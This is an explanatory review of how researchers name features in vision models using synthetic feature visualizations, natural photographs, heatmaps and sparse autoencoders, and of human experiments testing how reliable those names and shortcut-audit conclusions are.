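# How reliable are the names people give to vision-model features after looking at feature visualizations?

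## How a feature in a vision model gets a name

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and returns an answer about it, such as the kind of object it shows. To understand how a model reaches its answers, researchers often try to describe its internal parts in ordinary words, saying for example that one part responds to fur and another to wires. They usually find these words by collecting photographs and synthetic images that drive a part to its highest values, then writing down what the images seem to share. Auditors can then use the names to argue that a model takes shortcuts, meaning that it relies on something that only tends to appear alongside the object.

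In an early case, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described generating images from an image classifier in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They picked a class, started with random noise and gradually adjusted the image to raise the network's score for that class. For "dumbbell", they got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded from these images that the network had not fully separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and guessed that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm. The guess is sensible, but the post gives no count of the training photographs and no test of whether the network could recognise a dumbbell lying on a floor by itself.

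### Units and activations

A unit is one measurable component of a network, usually a single neuron or a channel. A neuron takes the numbers $x$ that come out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$u(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The result is the unit's activation. A convolutional network applies the same weights at each position in the image, so a channel produces a grid of activations, one per position. Averaging over the grid gives one number for the image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a looser definition, in which a unit can be anything in the network that yields a single number per input. They treat a name as a verbal approximation of the function from image to activation. A reader can tell from a good name which images produce high values and which do not.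 The word "feature" refers to whatever a unit responds to, and in practice often to the unit itself.

Units in the layer just before the output have a special attraction for auditors. In many classifiers the score for class $k$ is a plain weighted sum of their activations $\varphi_j(x)$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\varphi_j(x) + b_k$$

Unit $j$ therefore adds exactly $w_{kj}\,\varphi_j(x)$ to the score for class $k$ on image $x$. An auditor can rank the units by this product and have people look at only the few that contribute most.

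### Making an image for a unit

A feature visualization is a synthetic image made by changing pixels step by step until a chosen unit activates strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method, which they called "activation maximization", in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), using small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural scenes. They kept the network's weights fixed and started with an image of random pixel values. Then they computed the gradient of the activation, which is how fast the activation would rise as each pixel became slightly brighter. They moved the pixels a short way along the gradient, rescaled the image to a standard overall strength, and repeated these steps until the activation stopped rising. To their surprise, most of their nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern.

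With classifiers of ordinary photographs, the bare recipe mostly yields noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare the result to an optical illusion for neural networks: a field of fine-grained patterns that activates the unit strongly and means nothing to a person. The usual remedy is a regularizer, a term that penalizes images for looking unnatural. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

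$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the unit on image $x$ and $R(x)$ is the penalty. Each step of the search becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The middle term raises the activation, the last one lowers the penalty, and the researcher sets the step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ by trial.

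The resulting image depends heavily on the regularizer $R$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) penalized the sum of the squared pixel values. Other researchers penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths the image but also discourages real edges. Olah and colleagues shifted, rescaled and rotated the image slightly before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns robust to these changes could build up. Researchers can also search among the outputs of a second network trained to produce realistic images. This gives the most photographic results, but, as Olah and colleagues point out, it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the unit and which from the image generator. Every regularizer creates a milder form of this problem, because the image an annotator interprets partly reflects the researcher's preferences about how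 images should look.

Another option is to change the model. A robust model is trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the training images, while robust training minimizes the average error after each image has been altered, within a small limit, in the most damaging way. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran gradient ascent without a regularizer on both kinds of model. The standard model produced images that looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image. The robust model produced recognizable features, and the same unit produced the same kind of content from different starting images. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, and Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, both built audits on robust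 models for this reason. However, few people deploy robust models, because robust training reduces accuracy somewhat. The auditor therefore has to show separately that the findings carry over to other classifiers.

### Photographs, heatmaps and longer lists of features

The older alternative to synthesis is to run the model over a large set of photographs and keep those with the highest activations, often the top nine. These photographs, called natural exemplars, are hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the viewer cannot tell whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and the top nine may all show just one of several things the unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues had already given this difficulty as a reason to synthesize images in 2009.

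Olah and colleagues made the same case more strongly, arguing that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. But one of their examples shows that a single synthetic image can still mislead. The image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so they revised the guess to fur texture. The photographs broadly supported the new guess, and one of them showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure whether synthetic images or photographs better help people predict such internal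 activations, and it found that photographs do.

To narrow down what matters in a photograph, researchers overlay a heatmap that marks the parts they credit with the activation. Simonyan and colleagues made an early version for class scores. They displayed the size of the score's derivative with respect to each pixel, because a small change to a pixel affects the score most where the derivative is largest. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes heatmaps, which concern the network's response to one image, from feature visualizations, which attempt to show what a unit is sensitive to in general.

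Some units have no good name to find. Olah and colleagues displayed one that responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Many researchers now put a sparse autoencoder between the model and the annotator to deal with such mixtures. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard form. From an activation vector $x$ the autoencoder computes

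$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$. The first part keeps the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to the original, and the second charges for every active entry in the list. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, and people name these directions just as they name neurons. The hope is that each holds a single concept, though nothing in the formula guarantees it.

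Researchers now use all these aids together. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted 3,840 or 7,680 features from each of six vision models and explained every tested feature to participants with one synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (November 2026) surveyed 32 people, showing them the five images that most strongly activated each feature, along with their activation maps. What people name has changed a good deal since 2015, but their part in the procedure is much the same.

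### From pictures to an audit finding

A shortcut audit compiles a list of the shortcuts a model uses from the names of its features. Singla and Feizi call a cue core if it is always part of the object that defines the class, and spurious if it is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it. In one of their examples, a unit activated strongly on a photograph of a cougar with wires in the picture, and the heatmap covered both the cougar and the wires. When they altered the photograph by gradient steps to raise the activation further, the wires stood out. An auditor would then take four steps, each of which can fail in a different way: guess that wires are what the unit's strongly activating images have in common, name the unit "wires", judge wires spurious for the class "cougar", and report that the classifier relies on wires to recognise cougars.

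The images people use to name a feature can mislead them. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process synthetic images and photographs largely along different paths, so a visualization may reveal little about how a network handles photographs. Photographs can also mislead, depending on which ones are chosen. Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a model that learned from images alone, and found one that fired on the Brazilian scenes they had chosen. But pictures of lamps activated it most strongly in ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs.

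A rater can guess wrongly what the images share even when the images are fair, as with the dog's head that was really fur. Even a correct guess can lead to a name that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that activates only on pets, and six photographs of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow a name because it misses the cat. "Animal" is too broad, but a rater who sees only the three photographs that activate the unit can't tell, since all three show animals. The rater would also have to see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues say that showing raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly is perhaps the most common way of checking a name.

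Judging whether a feature is core or spurious takes less precision than naming it, so the judgment can be right even when the name is wrong. Someone who writes "fence" for a unit that responds to wires will still call the cue spurious for cougars. Mistaking the wires for fur would reverse the judgment, because fur is part of the animal. Singla and Feizi concede that their method may miss signals with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, which neither heatmaps nor amplified images can display.

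The last step, concluding that the model relies on the named feature, is the largest. Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish three situations that a phrase like "spurious feature" tends to blur, using hummingbirds and bird feeders as the example. Feeders are correlated with the class if they often appear in hummingbird photographs but also exist without hummingbirds. They become a spurious feature once the classifier has learned to treat them as a sign of the class. They are harmful if a feeder alone is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird". Looking at top photographs of hummingbirds establishes the correlation but very little else.

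### Three claims about one name

Reports of named features tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that the images help people predict how the unit responds. To test this, an experimenter shows participants reference images to explain the unit, then asks them to make predictions about query images. Participants can do well without knowing the right word for the feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 initial participants studied five strongly activating images for each of two features, then rated the activation at sixteen places in each of ten images as low, medium or high.

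Whether the name is accurate is a separate question, and it depends on what a reader would expect from the words alone. Participants in the November 2026 survey picked the best of several labels while looking at a feature's five strongest images. Their answers show which of those labels best fits the five images, but that label could still be too broad, for the reason shown in the pet example.

The third claim is that the model's decision depends on the named thing. To test this, an experimenter has to change either the picture, for instance by removing the wires, or the activation. Stevens and colleagues change the activation. They encode the activations with the sparse autoencoder, alter the value of one feature, decode, add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and compare the model's output before and after. *FADE* (2025), a framework for scoring feature descriptions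 automatically, also treats causal influence on the output as a separate assumption and scores it separately from how well the words match the activations.

The dumbbell example does not fit neatly among these claims. The unit was the class output, so anything that raised its activation also raised the score for "dumbbell", and the arms are some evidence that the network depended on them. But the picture contained both arms and dumbbells, so it cannot show whether an arm alone would have been enough for the network to answer "dumbbell", or whether the network would have misclassified a dumbbell without an arm.

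Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Colin and colleagues point out that people may be able to predict where a feature will fire but have no words for it. A unit named "wires" can respond to wires as its name says, yet add almost nothing to the score for "cougar" because its weight $w_{kj}$ is close to zero. A wrong name for a unit that does affect the score is more dangerous for an auditor. Suppose a classifier depends on the fur unit, but the annotator has named it "dog's head". Switching the unit off will change the model's answers, which will seem to confirm the name. The auditor will then warn users about dogs' heads without thinking to check the spoons.

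## Choosing the images: synthetic visualizations or natural photographs

Before anyone can name a unit, the auditor has to choose which images to show. In experiments with people, photographs have done better than synthetic images. The usual argument for synthetic images is that photographs mix the cause of an activation with whatever accompanies it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show whole birds.

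### The first comparison

Borowski and colleagues ran their comparison on Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that researchers had used for much of the early work on feature visualization. Each unit they studied was a channel. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to make synthetic images that maximized or minimized the channel's activation, with an extra term in the objective to make the images differ from one another. They also ran the network on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and took photographs from among those that activated the channel most and least.

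In a typical trial, the participant saw nine strongly activating reference images on one side of the screen, nine weakly activating ones on the other, and two query images in the middle. The query images were always photographs, one from each end of the ranking, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Participants answered by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to an image, which recorded both their choice and their confidence. They could take as long as they liked and learned the right answer after every trial. Borowski and colleagues designed the trials to get the best performance they could, so the participants' scores are closer to an upper limit than to what annotators would achieve in ordinary work.

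Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Choosing between the two query images without references, they did little better than guessing. Synthetic images helped a good deal, but photographs cut the error rate further, from 18% to 8%. On the trials they got right, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and reported high confidence much more often.

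For the second experiment, Borowski and colleagues recruited 23 people, ten of them experts, and tested 80 units. This time they varied the number of reference images (one or nine of each kind) and whether they included weakly activating images. Natural photographs outperformed synthetic visualizations in all four layouts.

| References on the screen | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
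| First experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second experiment: one strong, none weak | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The score for photographs barely changed between the two experiments when the layout was the same, while the score for synthetic images fell by ten points. The second experiment used different people and mostly different units, and either could explain the drop. The 82% figure is the higher of two estimates of how much synthetic images help.

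Two side results matter for anyone planning an audit. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (p = 0.44), although a sample of 23 could easily miss a modest difference. The choice of units also mattered little. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were chosen because they looked especially easy to interpret, and most of these came from a gallery that Olah and colleagues had published. Participants did slightly better on these nine. The difference was not significant for synthetic images or photographs alone, but it was when Borowski and colleagues pooled the two (p = 0.035). The examples shown in publications are therefore only a little easier to interpret than average.

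Photographs were not more helpful for every unit. For one unit, nine of the ten participants chose correctly with photographs and only four with synthetic images, but for another unit these numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues thought that the hard cases tended to have very varied reference images, or images whose common element matched no familiar human concept. Participants also disagreed about how intuitively the synthetic images explained a set of photographs. Their ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100, varied widely and averaged near zero. A few participants found the synthetic images exhausting to work with, and four said that their first gut feeling about them was the most reliable.

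### Whether the comparison was fair

An obvious objection is that photographs had an advantage as references because the query images were also photographs. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues summarize the task as deciding which of the middle images looks more like the strongly activating ones. A participant could do this by matching colours or scenery, and a photograph of a meadow looks more like another photograph of a meadow than any synthetic image does.

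They reply that people mostly want to know how networks behave on natural images, so a test should use natural images. They add that defenders of synthetic images often see the lack of natural scenery as an advantage, because it is supposed to show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, synthetic images should have helped people predict the unit's response to photographs, but they helped less than photographs did.

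This is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but a weaker one if the aim is to name the feature. Suppose a participant looks at the photographs for the feather unit and concludes that it detects birds. Given a choice between a bird and a truck, the participant will pick the bird and be right, since the bird has feathers. The 92% can therefore include many trials in which the participant had the wrong name in mind. Participants can also choose correctly by matching images that look alike, which requires no idea of the feature at all.

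The synthetic images also activated the units roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so participants were in effect studying a more extreme response in the synthetic condition. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once activation matched that of a natural exemplar, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. For this method at least, recognizable content appears only at activations far above those that photographs produce.

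### Nine models

A result from one old network might not hold for the models people use now, so Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with nine models. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The set also included two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together, and a robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

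The participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each did at least five practice trials and then 40 real ones, with feedback throughout. A few trials had obvious answers, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 responses on 767 units and kept the 76,000 that passed all their checks for problems such as missed attention checks, implausibly fast work or repeat participation.

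Zimmermann and colleagues also had to make the synthetic images comparable across models. Olah and colleagues had tuned their settings for GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that these worked badly on other models. Sometimes the same settings didn't even suit two units in the same layer. They ran each optimization for at least 2,500 steps, until progress levelled off. Then they searched for the strongest diversity term at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as much as the best photograph. They found no method they trusted for the two vision transformers, because the existing one added so much noise to the image that they considered it a random search. The comparison between synthetic images and photographs therefore covers seven of the nine models.

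Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for all seven models. People were right about 80% of the time with photographs, whichever model the units came from. Synthetic images worked best for GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. They were substantially and significantly more helpful for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, in line with earlier claims that robust models yield clearer synthetic images. Photographs were still far more helpful for the robust model, so an auditor has reason to use them there too.

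Zimmermann and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether larger models or larger training sets make individual units easier to understand, and found that they did not. Most differences between models were too small to be significant, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored slightly below GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, better classifiers tended to score lower. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they had decided beforehand would be large enough to matter in practice. Smaller differences may exist, but there is no evidence in the data that annotators will find a more capable model's features easier to name.

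Participants were more confident with photographs than with synthetic images for every model tested with both. With photographs, they were also right more often when they reported high confidence than when they reported low confidence, for almost all the models. With synthetic images, this was true for two models at most. An auditor who discards the names that annotators feel unsure of would therefore probably remove some of the errors if the annotators had studied photographs, but few if they had studied synthetic images.

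All these scores come from query images at the extremes of each unit's activation range. Accuracy dropped steeply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images.

### Getting the answer by elimination

A participant can do well at this task without knowing what the unit detects. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the query images shows corn, the participant can infer that the other one is the answer. Colin and colleagues use this example to argue that earlier studies partly measured how well people rule out the wrong image.

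To find out how much elimination helps, they took trials from the nine-model study and replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. They kept the weakly activating references. If participants had been relying on their understanding of the feature, their accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%. For units in the ordinary ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Both scores are significantly above chance, and elimination evidently helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

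This reverses the order of the two models. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so ResNet-50 looked slightly easier to understand. But ResNet-50's score is about 23 points above what people scored with uninformative images, while ViT-B/32's is about 27 points above. Colin and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot compare raw scores from this task across models.

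Subtraction is only one way to correct for elimination, though, and another gives a different order again. Suppose that a participant understands the unit in a share $k$ of trials and always answers those correctly, and in the remaining trials does as well as people do by elimination alone, with accuracy $b$. The overall accuracy is then

$$p = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

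This gives $(0.83 - 0.60)/0.40$ for ResNet-50 and $(0.80 - 0.536)/0.464$ for ViT-B/32, both about 0.57. On this assumption the models are tied, and people understood the unit in somewhat more than half the trials, well below what the raw scores suggest. The assumption is crude, since people can partly understand a unit, but the calculation shows that the reversed order is about as fragile as the original one. The original gap of three points was well below the ten that Zimmermann and colleagues considered important, so their main conclusion does not depend on it. The more serious problem is that Colin and colleagues measured the effect of elimination for only two of the nine models, so elimination could be hiding or exaggerating differences among the others.

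Elimination may also explain part of the advantage of photographs. Both kinds of reference image were used with the same models and the same task, so the difference between them cannot come from elimination generally working better for some models than for others. But elimination may well be easier with photographs, because the weakly activating references are then photographs too and might show the same corn as one of the query images, whereas synthetic patterns are harder to match to a cornfield. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so nobody knows how much elimination contributed when the references were synthetic.

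Borowski and colleagues had already collected the data that come closest to an answer. Some participants in their first experiment said they looked for the weakly activating query image and chose the other one, so the second experiment varied the layout. When the screen showed one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, people were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image. Photographs also led with nine strongly activating references and no weak ones. People could not use weak references to eliminate a query image in these layouts, so elimination of this kind cannot fully explain the photographs' advantage.

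Elimination may be part of the explanation. In the second experiment, photographs led by 8 points with one reference image and by 19 points with the full set of eighteen. Going from one image to eighteen raised the score for photographs by 18 points and the score for synthetic images by only 7. Extra examples of what activates the unit could account for some of that difference and elimination for the rest. The evidence from the one-image layout is also weaker than the headline result. Each of the 23 participants did only 20 such trials with each kind of image, and the error ranges, 60–70% for synthetic images and 69–77% for photographs, just overlap. Photographs remain the better choice for helping people predict a unit's response, but their lead is probably smaller than the largest published figures suggest.

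Elimination may also explain why Borowski and colleagues, looking back through individual trials, were often surprised by participants' correct answers and could not say how participants had reached them. An auditor should therefore be cautious about taking such a score as a sign that annotators have understood a unit. The auditor can leave out the weakly activating references during the test, or repeat some trials with mid-ranked photographs and see how far above 50% people still score.

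### Newer synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested one method of making synthetic images and left open whether other methods would do better. Researchers have since introduced at least two newer methods and tested each with human participants.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which sets how strong it is, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. When Fel and colleagues made synthetic images for a vision transformer with the older method, they found far more energy in the fine, rapidly changing waves than photographs contain. MACO rules this out from the start. It fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural images and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

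$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, and $a$ is the unit's activation. Searching over the phases makes sense because people recognize objects mainly by them. MACO can also accumulate the gradients from the search into a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that the optimization barely changed.

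Fel and colleagues tested the images on 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, with a square hiding a different part of each, and had to say which copy the unit would respond to more strongly. One group saw images made by the older method, two groups saw MACO images (one with the transparency mask and one without), and a control group saw no explanation. The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with masked MACO images as with no explanation, and about two and a half times as high with unmasked ones. The difference between the two MACO groups was not significant. The older images gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

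That last finding fits poorly with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured for images of the older kind. But Fel and colleagues used a different task, and two of their three models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, are harder for the older method than GoogLeNet. They also tested only class outputs, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "hot dog", so a participant who recognized the object in the synthetic image knew most of what there was to know about the unit. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to units deep inside a network, which may respond to something with no everyday name.

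The experiment's pilot had a problem much like elimination. One of the two squares often landed on the background, and people in the control group were right in 83% of trials without having seen any explanation. Fel and colleagues then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. Without a control group, they could have mistaken the high accuracy for evidence that people understood the model.

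No group in the main experiment saw photographs as references, so the experiment cannot show whether MACO closes the gap with photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that presents the experiment again, lists the same four groups. Fel and colleagues cite the finding that photographs are more useful, and recommend synthetic images as a supplement to other methods. The 2026 naming study by Colin and colleagues used MACO images only as a supplement, so its results cannot show what the images added.

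Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, moved further towards photographs. They gave up maximizing the activation. Their method starts from a set of real reference images, either photographs of a class or the crops that activate a unit most, and records the activations they produce in earlier layers. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its own activations have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, the method sorts both lists of values and penalizes the squared difference between values of the same rank:

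$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - z'_{(i)}\big)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest value for the synthetic image and $z'_{(i)}$ the $i$-th largest for the references, averaged over the set. A pattern that repeats all over the image now carries a penalty, because it produces more high activations than real photographs do. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. Without such weights, a unit for beaks could produce a picture full of grass, simply because birds often stand on it.

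Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a synthetic image matched a class name, and how well it matched the real crops that most activated a unit. VITAL images received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the competing ones. Participants also described images of classes in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description came to the true class name. VITAL again did clearly better than MACO and the other methods. It also came first in another test where people chose between options, as in the MACO experiment.

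These results show that VITAL makes more recognizable synthetic images, but they don't change the conclusion about photographs, which were used as the standard for judging the synthetic images and were not tested as alternative explanations. The rating task also somewhat favours VITAL, because the method builds its images to resemble strongly activating crops and participants rated the resemblance to such crops. Building from photographs also gives up some of the original reason for synthesizing images. If the crops for a unit nearly always contain a bird feeder, a method that imitates their activations may reproduce the feeder whether or not the unit responds to it. Görgün and colleagues use the contribution weights to prevent this, so the reliability of the image depends on the reliability of the weights.

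Auditors have another reason not to overvalue recognizable images. In the free description task, participants scored well by naming the class. An auditor looking for shortcuts wants people to mention the arm attached to the dumbbell, and fewer might do so if the picture of the dumbbell were cleaner. Fel and colleagues warn more generally that an image may have to depart from the statistics of natural photographs to reveal something useful about a model, including its spurious features.

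### Showing both

Showing people both photographs and synthetic images seems sensible, since the two fail in different ways and some units are clearer from one than from the other. Borowski and colleagues suggested testing the combination, but the closest recent test used an AI model instead of human participants.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make synthetic images by editing real ones. They encode a photograph with a vision model, use a sparse autoencoder to turn one feature down or up, and decode the result into a picture. Comparing the two versions should show what the feature contributes. In one example, the photographs that strongly activated a feature suggested that it responded to something about a bird's tail, but this could have been its colour, its pose or the fact that the bird was flying. Turning the feature up made the tail feathers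 whiter.

They then gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs activated the feature more. For each dataset, they used 1,000 features with five pairs of photographs each. They chose pairs that the vision model represented similarly overall but that differed sharply in how much they activated the feature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for features of the vision model DINOv3 on ImageNet and on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs.

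| Evidence given to the AI judge | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description only | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Strong photographs and edited images | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Strong and weak photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong and weak photographs and edited images | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding edited images to strongly activating photographs raised accuracy by about two points for birds and lowered it by about three for ImageNet. Across the four datasets and two vision models that Gu and colleagues tried, edited images improved on the combination of strong and weak photographs in seven of eight cases, but always by less than two points. The edits were also unreliable, moving the activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time when Gu and colleagues checked features of this kind. An annotator comparing the two versions of a photograph will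 therefore sometimes see a change that does not reflect the feature.

Weakly activating photographs helped far more, adding 6.7 points for birds. In the earlier task, such photographs let people answer by elimination. That was harder here because every photograph in NABirds shows a bird, so the AI judge could not dismiss one as the wrong sort of object. Weakly activating photographs evidently also help by showing where a feature stops, as in the example of the pet detector. An auditor could reasonably include them when annotators are naming a feature and remove them when testing whether the annotators have understood it. Whether people would benefit as much as the AI judge did is untested.

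The first row of the table gives reason for caution about names in general. The same AI model wrote the descriptions after looking at strongly activating photographs, but it predicted the feature's behaviour less well from those descriptions than from the photographs. This was true for every dataset and both vision models. The difference was small for ImageNet and larger for the birds and cars, where neighbouring features differ in details that are hard to put into words.

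## Testing whether people can tell which part of an image matters

Someone who picks a photograph of a bird over one of a truck as the image that activates a unit more may know only that the unit has something to do with birds. Auditors usually need to know more, because the cues they want to tell apart occur in the same photographs. A unit that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to dogs' faces may have nearly the same list of strongest photographs, as may a unit that responds to a cougar and one that responds to the wires in front of it. To choose between names for a unit in such cases, the auditor has to work out which part of the photograph raises the activation.

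### The argument for synthetic images

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization is good at showing which part of an image a unit responds to. Apart from the regularizer's effect, the search changes a pixel only if the change raises the unit's activation. If a unit responds only to snouts, adding ears doesn't raise its activation, so the synthetic image need not include them, whereas a photograph of a dog includes the ears anyway. They showed photographs and a synthetic image for each of four units from a middle layer of Inception V1. The captions give two possible labels for each unit: baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. The photographs suggest the first label in each pair and the synthetic images the second.

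Olah and colleagues still saw a use for photographs. They wrote that photographs have "a big advantage" in variety, because a researcher can also look at those that activate a unit moderately or hardly at all, while optimization usually gives one extreme example. They warned that asking for several different synthetic images can bring in unrelated content, such as eyes. They also wrote that weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces images that have less to do with what the network encounters in use, while strong regularization makes the images look realistic but may bring the correlations back.

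The argument has two weak points. The search may include irrelevant things in the image, as Görgün and colleagues argue with their example of grass in the picture for a beak unit. Even if a synthetic image contains only what causes the activation, a person still has to recognize it, and four examples cannot show how often people do.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can tell which part of an image matters to a unit in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, published two years before the nine-model comparison. They reasoned that people who know what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how that response changes when part of the image is hidden.

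They tested 18 channels of Inception V1, two from each of nine layers. For each channel they took ten of the photographs that activated it most, out of about 600,000 from ImageNet's training set. They then tried a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels at every possible position in each photograph. The square was 40% as wide as the image, so it covered 16% of the area. If $x_p$ is the photograph with the square at position $p$, and $a$ is the channel's activation, they kept the two positions

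$$p_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_p a(x_p), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \arg\max_p a(x_p)$$

At $p_{\text{low}}$ the square hides the part of the picture that most affects the unit's activation, and at $p_{\text{high}}$ it leaves that part visible. Participants saw these two query images below the original photograph and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Because both came from the same photograph, participants could not succeed by matching scenery or ruling out the wrong kind of object, unlike in the earlier task.

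Each participant worked with one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images, made by the method of Olah and colleagues
- nine strongly activating photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs, blurred except for the square region that activated the unit most
- no reference images

The experiment involved 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and two experts, the study's first authors. The instructions referred to images that a machine "favored", so the workers needed no knowledge of neural networks. Those with reference images had to answer every trial in a practice round correctly before they could start. They then did 18 real trials without feedback, mixed with three easy ones to catch inattentive workers. The analysis used 50 workers per condition who had passed every check.

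### A small benefit from every kind of reference

The abstract gives an accuracy of 68 ± 4% with synthetic images, but the results section gives 67 ± 4%. The table uses the figure from the results section. The margins for workers are two standard errors.

| Who or what chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| Workers with no references | 60 ± 3% |
| Workers with synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
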